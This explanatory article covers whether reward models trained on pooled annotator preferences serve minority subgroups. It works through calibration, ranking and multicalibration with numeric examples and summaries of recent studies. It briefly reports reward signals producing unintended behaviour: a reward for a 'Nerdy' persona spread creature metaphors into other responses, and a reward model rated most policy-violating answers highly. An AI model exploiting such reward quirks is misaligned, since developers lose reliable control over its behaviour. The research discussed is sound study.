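# Can reward models be made reliable for every annotator subgroup at once?

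## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to be reliable for a group?

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers. Developers train it to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its scores in place of a person's judgment while they train the AI system. This saves money because training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, requires judgments on far more answers than anyone would pay people to read.

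The people who supply the judgments, known as raters or annotators, do not all want the same thing. Developers usually still fit one reward model to everyone's choices without recording who made them, a practice called pooled training. The resulting model can predict well across the whole pool but poorly for particular groups within it. One proposed fix is multicalibration, a guarantee that predictions are right on average within many overlapping groups at once. Whether multicalibration can fix this depends on what a reward model's score predicts and what "reliable" means.

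### From comparisons to scores

A language model first learns to continue text, then to imitate answers that people have written. A third stage uses people's comparisons of answers. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, the practical reason for this stage is that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

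A comparison is one rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. The survey takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. The prompt was a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The record doesn't show whether the name or the added caution led to that choice, because comparisons generally record which answer a rater chose but not why.

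Commercial developers collect similar data. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for tasks including "preference selection". At Microsoft AI (2026), annotators from several vendors see multiple answers side by side and score each from 1 to 5.

To get from choices to scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The chance that a rater prefers *y* to another answer *y′* is then a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

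$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A lead of 0.85 gives 0.70, a lead of 1.39 gives 0.80, and a deficit of 0.85 gives 0.30. The predictions depend only on differences, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. A score on its own therefore doesn't show how much people like an answer. The assumption also excludes circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, because no three scores can be ordered that way.

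The score itself usually comes from a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Pooled training adjusts this network to minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the choices that raters made:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here *y*⁺ is the answer the rater chose in comparison *i* and *y*⁻ is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the rater's choice. No variable in the loss identifies the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, leaving the rater out means assuming that all annotators share one underlying set of preferences, which they plainly do not.

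*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what the procedure recovers when the assumption is false. It proves that the loss equals a constant plus a measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the share of choices in the data that went to each answer and the share that the model predicts. The distance is averaged over pairs of answers, with more weight on the pairs that raters compared more often. If some set of scores reproduces all the shares, minimising the loss finds it. Otherwise the result is the closest fit that a single score per answer allows. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but they establish that the training target is the share of the pool's choices that went to each answer.

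### A pool of 1,000 raters

Suppose a developer hires 1,000 raters and asks each to make one comparison between a cautious answer, full of caveats, and a direct one. Group A has 800 raters, 80% of whom prefer the cautious answer. Group B has 200 raters, 30% of whom prefer it. That makes 640 cautious choices from A and 60 from B, for a total of 700 and a pooled rate of 70%.

The average loss is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability that the cautious answer wins. This loss is smallest at *p* = 0.70, so pooled training puts the cautious answer 0.85 points ahead. Training on group A alone would put it 1.39 points ahead, and training on group B alone would put it 0.85 points behind. The 0.70 accurately describes the pool, but it depends on the mix of raters, and with 500 from each group it would have been 0.55.

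Carelessness cannot explain group B's 30%, so these raters must want a different answer. Researchers model carelessness, as Liu and colleagues describe, by multiplying the score difference by a number representing the rater's reliability. A low positive value moves the rater's choices towards 50%, but no positive value can move them past 50% to the other side, where group B's 30% lies.

### What the scores are for

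Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the policy against it. The policy is the AI system's rule for choosing answers, formally a probability for every possible answer to a prompt. Training pushes it towards answers with high scores while a penalty holds it near its starting point, the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

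The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the new policy and the reference policy, weighted by τ. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by the exponential of their score difference divided by τ, so the size of a score gap matters as well as its sign. A simpler use of the reward model, best-of-*N* sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, generates *N* answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but the most common method, direct preference optimization, relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

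Learned reward models are now one source of reward among several. Microsoft AI combines one, trained exclusively on human preference data, with AI judges and automatic checks. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model of that name, describes a similar mix. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional scalar reward models. It uses automatic checks where a task permits them and, elsewhere, a language model that grades answers against written criteria, supported by a small set of human annotations.

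Automatic checks suit mathematics and code but not helpfulness, tone or style, for which Liu and colleagues still consider human feedback necessary. The question of reliability across groups also applies to AI judges, because their verdicts can match some people's tastes better than others'.

A small error in the reward for one use of an AI system can evidently change the system's behaviour in other uses. OpenAI's models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced it to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to favour outputs with creature words over outputs to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit also grew in responses where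 nobody had selected it.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

The measure developers most often have in mind is pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the cautious answer always has the higher score, so the model is right whenever a rater chose caution. That happens in 70% of comparisons overall, 80% of group A's and 30% of group B's, which is worse than chance. Raters also disagree within each group, so for comparisons of this kind no fixed ordering can exceed 80% accuracy in group A or 70% in group B. A low figure may therefore reflect a divided group as much as a bad model.

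Calibration concerns the probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the comparisons to which it gives a predicted probability *v*, the share with that outcome is *v*. The standard summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and take

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b - p_b \rvert$$

where *n_b* is the number of comparisons in bin *b*, *n* the total, *o_b* the share of the bin in which the outcome occurred, and *p_b* the average prediction in the bin. The outcome here is a choice of the cautious answer. To get the error for a group, do the same sum over that group's comparisons only. The example needs a single bin, as the model predicts 0.70 every time.

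| | Raters | Chose cautious | Observed rate | Predicted | Calibration error | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 70% |
| Group A | 800 | 640 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 (too low) | 80% |
| Group B | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 (too high) | 30% |

A prediction of 0.70 is exactly right for the pool but wrong for each group. It implies 560 cautious choices from group A, which made 640, and 140 from group B, which made 60, so the model is 80 too low for group A and 80 too high for group B. Whenever two groups make up the whole pool and the pooled average is right, their errors must cancel, so the smaller group has the larger error per person, here four times as large.

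The third meaning is correct ranking. A reward model ranks two answers correctly for a group if it gives the higher score to the answer that more of the group prefer. The model in the example ranks the pair correctly for group A, despite a calibration error of 0.10, but wrongly for group B, where the error is big enough to put its prediction on the wrong side of 50%. Pair accuracy counts every member's choice, but ranking depends only on the majority's, so the 160 members of group A who chose the direct answer lower the model's pair accuracy without making its ranking wrong.

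Good ranking and good calibration don't guarantee each other. If the model had predicted 0.99 for the cautious answer, its ranking and pair accuracy would be unchanged, but its calibration error for the pool would rise from 0 to 0.29. Conversely, suppose half of all comparisons are about medical questions, where 90% of raters choose the cautious answer, and half are about cooking, where 10% do. A model that always predicts 0.50 is perfectly calibrated overall but is no help in ranking answers. Calibration averages over every comparison that gets the same prediction, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

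All three measures are calculated on existing comparisons, so none covers what happens once training starts. The policy then moves towards high-scoring answers, including kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons the raters judged. Liu and colleagues warn that pair accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't ensure a good policy, because optimisation tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates. The same warning applies to calibration.

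### Rater groups and context groups

Groups A and B are rater groups. A rater group can be any set of annotators, such as people over 65, people who rank honesty above politeness, or people who nearly always pick the longer answer. A context group is a set of comparisons defined by the prompt or the answers, such as pairs in which one answer is a refusal. The medical and cooking questions above are also context groups, and the model that predicts 0.50 for both is wrong by 0.40 in each.

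Microsoft's report contains a real case of a context group that needs separate treatment. Microsoft AI audited answers from training and found that the reward model gave 3 or more out of 5 to 87.8% of those that broke the company's safety policy. An AI judge decided which answers broke the policy, and raters might have liked many of them, so this is not quite a calibration failure. The finding still led the company to overrule the reward model by giving the minimum reward to any answer that fails the safety check, whatever its other scores.

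Groups overlap because people and questions have more than one attribute. When a 70-year-old woman in Kenya compares two answers about blood pressure tablets, her choice counts toward the data on women, older raters, Kenyans and medical questions. Correcting the predictions for one of these groups shifts the predictions for the others. A model can also be accurate for broad groups but wrong for the narrower groups inside them. Suppose 400 raters are split evenly among younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and 70% of the younger women and older men choose the cautious answer, but only 30% of the older women and younger men do. A prediction of 0.50 is then exactly right for women, men, younger raters and older raters, but 0.20 too high for older women.

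A reward model takes the prompt and the answers as inputs, so it can learn to score medical answers differently from recipes. The rater is normally not an input, in which case the model gives the same comparison 0.70 whether it comes from group A or group B.

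## Do reward models that are accurate on average misrepresent minority judgments?

The example used 1,000 fictional raters, with a minority whose preferences were the opposite of the majority's. Testing whether real reward models fail real groups in this way requires data, ideally each group's pair accuracy and calibration error, computed on comparisons that its own members made. Most studies measure only approximations of these, and some of the approximations are loose.

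The remedy depends on why a model fails a group. The group may have supplied too few comparisons for the model to learn its preferences, in which case hiring more annotators from it should help. Its members may want different answers from other annotators, as group B did, and more data from them would move the pooled prediction towards their preferences and away from everyone else's. Or their choices may be noisier, perhaps because they were reading in a second language. Noise lowers pair accuracy for that group even if the model ranks every pair as its members would on a careful reading.

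### Evidence from scores alone

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard of pair accuracy. The main test used OpinionQA, which contains 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, along with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income and religion. Elle had each model score every possible answer to each question, showing it the question and the full list of answers each time.

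Scores are not yet opinions. To turn them into something comparable with a survey result, Elle applied a softmax, which converts the scores *r*(*q*, *c*) of the possible answers *c* to a question *q* into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{\exp r(q,c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp r(q,c')}$$

With two possible answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle calls the result the model's opinion distribution. For each question, the distance between this distribution and a group's actual answers is divided by the largest possible distance. The model's alignment with the group is 1 minus the average of these values across questions, so it ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

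On PRISM, the 75-country dataset that supplied the South African example, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. Alignment varied more with the choice of model than with the choice of group. On OpinionQA, the American survey, the models tended to align best and worst with the same groups. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was strongest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and weak for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). On PRISM the correlations for individual traits were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66, so the shared order is mainly a finding about OpinionQA.

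The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 well, but they matched people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups poorly.

Some of this is due to the measure, which can give high alignment to a model that barely distinguishes between answers. On a question with two answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance as Elle did for PRISM, a model that scores both answers equally gets an alignment of 0.83 with a group that splits 70 to 30, but only 0.62 with a group that splits 90 to 10. A model with nearly flat scores will therefore seem most aligned with the groups that are most divided internally. A model that scores the majority's answer four points higher gets only 0.64 with the 70–30 group, although it ranks the two answers as the group does. The size of the gap between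 scores depends on their scale, which is partly arbitrary, since multiplying both the scores and the penalty weight τ by ten leads to the same policy. Elle therefore puts more weight on the order of groups than on the absolute figures, but that order is calculated with the same softmax, so it can also depend on the scale.

The task also differs from the one reward models are trained for. They are trained to predict which AI answer people prefer, and a person can prefer an answer without sharing any opinion in it. The models are also old. Elle ran them between March and November 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters.

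Elle then tried to steer the scores towards particular groups by adding text to the prompt. One version gave a short description of a person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the last put a survey question about the trait, along with its answer, before the main question. All three had small effects, and most models matched the target group better without the added text.

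These results do not identify a cause. The survey respondents were not the people whose preferences trained the models, so the study cannot show whether a group had too few raters or its raters gave noisy judgments. At least one of the seven models, Starling, was trained on an AI's preferences rather than people's, so a shortage of minority raters is unlikely to be the direct cause there. Another possible cause is the opinions that the underlying language models had already picked up from their training text.

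Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) also worked from scores alone in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, and their evidence is weaker. They took 2,000 research papers from each of eight fields on the repository arXiv, used "write an abstract for a paper with this title" as the prompt, and had eight reward models score the real abstracts. The fields stand in for occupational groups such as physicists and economists. They count a model as fair if every field gets the same average score, and no model met this standard. For each model, the averages differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The two models ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest gaps, 10% and 12% of their average score, while the largest gap was 263%.

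However, a reward model's predictions depend only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a difference in average scores between prompts is not an error. This also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If two fields average 1 and 2 points, the gap is 67% of the overall average, but adding ten points to every score cuts it to 9% without changing any prediction. The test also includes no rater judgments, and its groups are context groups, meaning kinds of prompt. It therefore cannot distinguish a shortage of raters from disagreement or noise, or show whether any economist would disagree with the scores.

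### Evidence from raters' own choices

Two public datasets record who made each choice. In PRISM, participants talked with language models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. Some conversations were about values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything the participant liked. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers. Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025), has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For more than 2,500 sets of answers, it includes the choices of at least ten people, so their disagreements are directly visible.

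In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used both datasets to look for gaps between people with different levels of education. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by direct preference optimization, so they tested a policy rather than a separate reward model. They measured the preference margin, which is the log-probability the policy gives to the answer the rater chose minus the log-probability it gives to the one the rater rejected. A positive margin means the policy is more likely to produce the chosen answer than the rejected one.

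The margins varied considerably by education on both datasets, and the groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have below-average margins. This is hard to see in the usual average, which counts every comparison equally, because small groups have so little effect on it. Weighting the group means equally makes the small groups' low margins more visible.

This is probably the most direct sign of a minority gap in real preference data, but it is rough. Imai and colleagues show the group margins only as points on a chart. They tested 425 comparisons per dataset, so a group that made 2% of them would have made eight or nine. Log-probability also falls with every extra word, so a group that prefers longer answers can have lower margins for that reason alone.

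The pattern best fits a shortage of raters, since the smallest groups did worst. But a small group with unusual tastes or noisier choices would look the same on the chart. A cleaner test would be to add comparisons from the small groups, keep everything else fixed, and check whether their margins rose to match those of the larger groups.

Imai and colleagues changed the training method instead. Direct preference optimization multiplies every score difference by one fixed number, the assumed strength of preference. Their method, MixDPO, draws that number from a distribution it learns along with the policy, without any information about groups. On PRISM, with the larger model Pythia-2.8B, MixDPO raised margins over the standard method for age, gender, education and employment groups, and also raised the average margin over all comparisons.

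MixDPO lets people differ in how strongly they respond to a shared ranking, but that strength is always positive, so it cannot represent a group that ranks the answers in the opposite order. The improvement therefore suggests that some of the apparent disadvantage comes from variation in the strength or consistency of choices rather than from opposed tastes. This is not conclusive, because a bigger margin can mean either that the policy ranks a pair correctly for the first time or only that it favors the right answer more strongly in a pair it already ranked correctly.

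*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) suggests that demographic gaps are small. Raj trained one pooled reward model on the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others, where its pair accuracy was 64%. Raj then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 participants, relating the model's score for an answer to the rating that person gave it. The slope shows how much a person's rating rises with the score, and the intercept shows how generous the person is in general. Some people gave as few as six ratings, so Raj pulled each estimate towards the average, more strongly where there was less data.

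Only one of the 1,394 estimated slopes was negative. Someone whose preferences were the reverse of the pool's across the board would have a negative slope, so PRISM seems to contain almost nobody like that. But pulling estimates towards a positive average can hide a few true reversals. A slope also summarises all of a person's ratings, so a rater who shares the pool's preference for clear, correct answers but rejects its preferences in answers about religion will still have a positive slope.

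Demographic traits explained very little of how people's lines differed. Of the six traits Raj checked, only gender had a reliable link, and it accounted for under 2% of the variation in intercepts. Raj attributes the variation in slopes mainly to differences in people's values, with a signal about 15.6 times the rating noise. The evidence from this dataset therefore favours real differences, but between individuals more than between demographic groups. The lines describe how people use the rating scale, not which of two answers they choose. A group could also share an unusual preference on one subject without it showing in the lines.

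Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues more broadly that disagreement among annotators reflects real diversity and that models mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well. The position paper cites earlier studies in support and adds no measurements.

### Preferences that the data never recorded

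Small gaps on PRISM may be less reassuring than they look, because a comparison can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the dataset can't show which kind people prefer, however many religious raters the developer hires.

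To find out how often this happens, they commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, each with four answers to choose from. One was a Llama model's default answer. For most prompts, the other three were a balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values. The two scales came from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

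People in every country spread widely over both scales, but the English answers of the 21 language models tested fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt from the same model, as developers commonly do when collecting comparisons, only 15% of the sets on average included a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. Asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

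This affected training too. Zhang and colleagues used four common methods to try to move models towards each end of the two scales. The methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though those came from 21 different models, and all four improved substantially with the deliberately varied sets.

Another explanation, besides scarce raters, disagreement and noise, is that the answers on offer were too alike. This similarity can also hide gaps in accuracy between groups. If held-out comparisons rarely include the pairs on which groups would disagree, a reward model can look equally accurate for every group and still be wrong about those pairs once a policy starts to produce them. The survey does not show how often real users would want such a contrast, because the researchers chose answers that differed and excluded choices of the default answer from the main analysis. An AI judge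 classified the models' answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

### Tests with preferences built in

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by building the difference in preferences into the test. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) began with 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, they had Google's Gemini-3-Flash write one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

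Gemini-3-Flash had the best result, 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 75.51% on society and culture and 72.36% on arts and entertainment. When the researchers also gave it the user's list of points, it scored 98% to 99%, so the right answers were clear enough given what the user wanted.

The reward models in the main test had to predict preferences without any information about the user, so that gap of more than 20 points does not show carelessness about minorities. The models beat 50% because many users want things that most people want, such as a clear structure and practical advice. Some of the accuracy may also come from differences in general answer quality. Human annotators rated the answers that covered the user's points between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55.

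The preferences differ by design, so the benchmark shows how much real disagreement lowers the performance of a model that cannot tell users apart. Noise and the number of raters have little effect on this result. The benchmark provides little evidence about whether such disagreement is common, since no user actually chose between the answers, and it has no demographic groups.

Giving reward models information about the user did not always make them more accurate. When Ma and colleagues gave standard reward models a user's earlier questions, accuracy fell. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of points the user would probably want covered, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. They also trained reward models with and without a summary of the user. The summary helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but results were mixed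 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) made the task easier in one respect by stating the preference in the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer has its own prompt, written so that only that answer of the four is suitable. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, highly formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

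The best of the 24 reward models tested ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly. Two policies trained by direct preference optimization and used as reward models ranked about 55% correctly. On the harder task of scoring the right answer above three others, the best result was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The prompts stated the preferences these models needed to follow, so averaging over unidentified users cannot fully explain their errors. The models may favour certain qualities in general, such as detail and good organisation, so strongly that this outweighs a request for something else. Zhou and Li do not test whether that general preference comes from the mix of raters in the training data. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the quality control, while people inspected a fifth of the items. The preferences also concern style rather than the judgments of any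 group of people. The result is still relevant to minorities because it agrees with Elle's failed steering. A description of what someone wants does not reliably change a reward model's ranking unless the model has learned to use it.

### An analogy from predicting votes

The clearest measurements of the gap between average accuracy and subgroup accuracy come from a study of language models that predict votes. The study is only an analogy, because these are not reward models and votes are not comparisons of answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B each respondent's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked the models to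 predict the respondent's vote.

Individual accuracy was close to 85%, but the predicted Democratic share for some groups was wrong by 10 points or more. This can happen because mistakes only cancel out in a group's share when they go in opposite directions. In a group of 1,000 voters, 85% accuracy means 150 wrong predictions. If 75 Democrats are predicted to be Republicans and 75 Republicans are predicted to be Democrats, the predicted share is exactly right. If the split is 125 and 25, the share is off by 10 points.

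The group errors probably come from what the models infer from group membership. Leaving gender out of the profile cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, which suggests that both models gave gender too much weight. Leaving out race raised the average group error by more than 40%. Neither change lowered individual accuracy. Random variation in the models' answers does not explain the group errors, because asking several times and taking the majority answer did not reduce them. Nor does a shortage of minority raters directly explain them, because the models were not trained on these votes.

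Qi and colleagues found that telling the models to be fair did not work and could double the error for a group. They could detect this only because they had each respondent's reported vote, which let them compare the predicted and true vote shares for each group.

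## What does multicalibration guarantee, and how is it achieved?

Qi and colleagues found the errors in their vote predictions by comparing each group's predicted share with its actual share. A developer can apply the same comparison to a reward model by requiring its average prediction to match the average outcome in every group on a list. This requirement is called multiaccuracy. Multicalibration is stricter and also requires this match at each level of prediction within each group.

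Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), with decisions about people in mind. They describe a lender whose algorithm learns little about a poor community and gives everyone in it the same low estimated chance of repaying a loan. That estimate can be right on average for the community and still lead the lender to reject members who would repay.

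### The two definitions

Let *x* be everything the model receives about a comparison: the prompt, the two answers and, if the model is group-aware, information about the rater. Let *y* be 1 if the rater chose the cautious answer and 0 otherwise, and let *p*(*x*) be the predicted probability that *y* is 1. A group is a function *g*(*x*) that equals 1 for comparisons in the group and 0 for the rest. The model is multiaccurate on a collection of groups *G*, with tolerance α, if every group *g* in *G* satisfies

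$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p(x) - y \mid g(x)=1\,]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

It is multicalibrated if every group *g* and every predicted value *v* satisfy

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid g(x)=1,\; p(x)=v\,] - v\,\big| \le \alpha$$

The original definition exempts a small share of each group, since nobody can check a prediction that the model makes only a handful of times.

Recent papers usually combine all these conditions into one number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the multicalibration error as

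$$\mathrm{MC}(p;G) = \max_{g\in G}\; \sum_{v} \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\,\big]\Big|$$

For each group, the sum equals the group's expected calibration error multiplied by its share of all comparisons. The multicalibration error is the largest of these products. In the running example, the pooled model predicts 0.70 for everyone. The product is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 for group A and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 for group B, so the multicalibration error is 0.08.

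Weighting errors by group size gives small groups little protection. If a group supplies 1% of the comparisons and its predictions are all wrong by 0.40, it adds only 0.004 to the multicalibration error. Reducing that error to 0.01 limits the average error in a 20% group to 0.05 but doesn't protect the 1% group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error inside each group, although their guarantee covers only groups above a chosen minimum size. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate approach and divide the tolerance by the square root of the group's share. A tolerance of 0.01 then becomes 0.022 for the 20% group and 0.10 for the 1% group. To interpret a small multicalibration error, a reader therefore needs to know which version the developer used.

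### Why the groups cannot make conflicting demands

It may seem that a long list of overlapping groups could make demands that no model can meet. That cannot happen if the input *x* determines who belongs to which group. Let *p*\*(*x*) be the true probability of a cautious choice given everything in *x*. Take any group and collect the comparisons in it for which *p*\* is 0.80. Each has an 80% chance of a cautious choice, so on average 80% of them will turn out that way, whichever group they came from. In symbols,

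$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid g(x)=1,\, p^*(x)=v\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x) \mid g(x)=1,\, p^*(x)=v\,] = v$$

The argument works for any group, so *p*\* is multicalibrated for every collection at once. If the rater's group is an input, *p*\* is simply 0.80 for group A and 0.30 for group B. (A group-blind model has to give both groups the same prediction, so this way out is closed to it.)

Some other fairness conditions do conflict with accurate prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. In the first city, it rains on eight days, and the forecast every day is an 80% chance of rain. In the second, it rains on two days, and the forecast every day is 20%. Both forecasts are as good as they could be, but they fail a condition called balance, which requires the average forecast on days without rain to be the same in both cities.

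Nobody knows *p*\*, and in most interesting cases it is too complex to learn from a realistic amount of data. Multicalibration requires only that a model match *p*\* on average in each slice of each listed group.

### Patching the predictions

A developer could recalibrate groups A and B separately because no rater is in both. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, notes that this approach fails once groups overlap. A rater in two groups would get two corrected predictions, and they need not agree. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues makes one small correction at a time instead:

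1. Audit the model. For each group and each narrow band of predictions, compare the average prediction with the share of those comparisons that had the outcome.
2. Find a group and a band where the gap exceeds the tolerance, ignoring slices that are too small to measure.
3. Shift every prediction in that slice by the size of the gap, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Audit again with the new predictions, and stop when a full pass finds no gap.

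They start by predicting 1/2 for everyone, but a developer can equally well start from an existing reward model. In the running example, the developer gives the pooled model the rater's group as an input. The audit finds that group B's predictions are 0.40 too high, so the first patch lowers them from 0.70 to 0.30. The second patch raises group A's from 0.70 to 0.80.

Now we add a group C that contains 100 raters from A, 60 of whom chose the cautious answer, and 100 from B, 30 of whom did. The prediction for the members from B is already correct at 0.30, but the prediction for those from A is 0.80 and their true rate is 0.60. The third patch lowers that prediction to 0.60, which leaves group A miscalibrated. The 700 members of A outside C still have a prediction of 0.80, but 580 of them chose the cautious answer, a rate of 0.829. If the tolerance is below 0.029, the algorithm needs another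 pass.

| Slice to patch | Comparisons | Old prediction | New prediction | Fall in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B at 0.70 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| Group A at 0.70 | 800 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Group C at 0.80 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| Group A at 0.80 | 700 | 0.80 | 0.829 | 0.0006 |

After the fourth patch, the model is exactly calibrated for A, B, C and everyone together. Pair accuracy has risen from 70% to 78%, entirely because the first patch moved the predictions for group B to the other side of 0.50. The later patches corrected the probabilities without changing which answer ranks first.

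The algorithm for multiaccuracy is the same except that it shifts whole groups instead of slices. Starting again from 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B, the average prediction in group C is 0.55 and the true rate is 0.45. Shifting all of C down by 0.10 helps its members from A but harms its members from B, whose predictions were already right. Further shifts to A, B and C then partly compensate, and the predictions settle at these values:

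| Raters | Number | True rate | Multiaccurate model | Multicalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outside C | 700 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.829 |
| A, inside C | 100 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.60 |
| B, inside C | 100 | 0.30 | 0.227 | 0.30 |
| B, outside C | 100 | 0.30 | 0.373 | 0.30 |

The multiaccurate model is right on average for groups A, B and C, but its prediction is wrong in every row. In group B, the prediction is 0.073 too low for half the raters and 0.073 too high for the other half. Multicalibration rules this out because it checks the raters in B with a prediction of 0.227 separately from those with a prediction of 0.373.

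Patching is harder to apply to reward models because it changes the probabilities for pairs of answers, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. Suppose the scores imply a 0.70 chance that a rater prefers answer X to Y, and the same for Y over Z. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives 0.845 for X over Z. If a patch lowers a group's 0.70 predictions to 0.60, consistent scores would require 0.69 for X over Z, but the patch leaves that prediction at 0.845. No set of scores fits all three probabilities. The developer must either refit the scores, which can undo some of the calibration, or keep the patches as a separate correction to the probabilities.

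### Why the patching stops

Since one patch can spoil the work of another, the process might seem able to run for ever. It cannot, because every patch brings the predictions closer to *p*\*. Consider a slice that contains a share *s* of all comparisons and has an average gap δ between the true probability and the prediction. Adding δ to each prediction in the slice changes the average squared distance from *p*\* by

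$$s\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p-\delta)^2 - (p^*-p)^2\big] = s\,(-2\delta\cdot\delta + \delta^2) = -s\,\delta^2$$

where the expectation is over the slice. For the first patch, *s* is 0.2 and δ is −0.40, which gives the fall of 0.032 in the table. Cutting predictions off at 0 or 1 can only bring them closer still.

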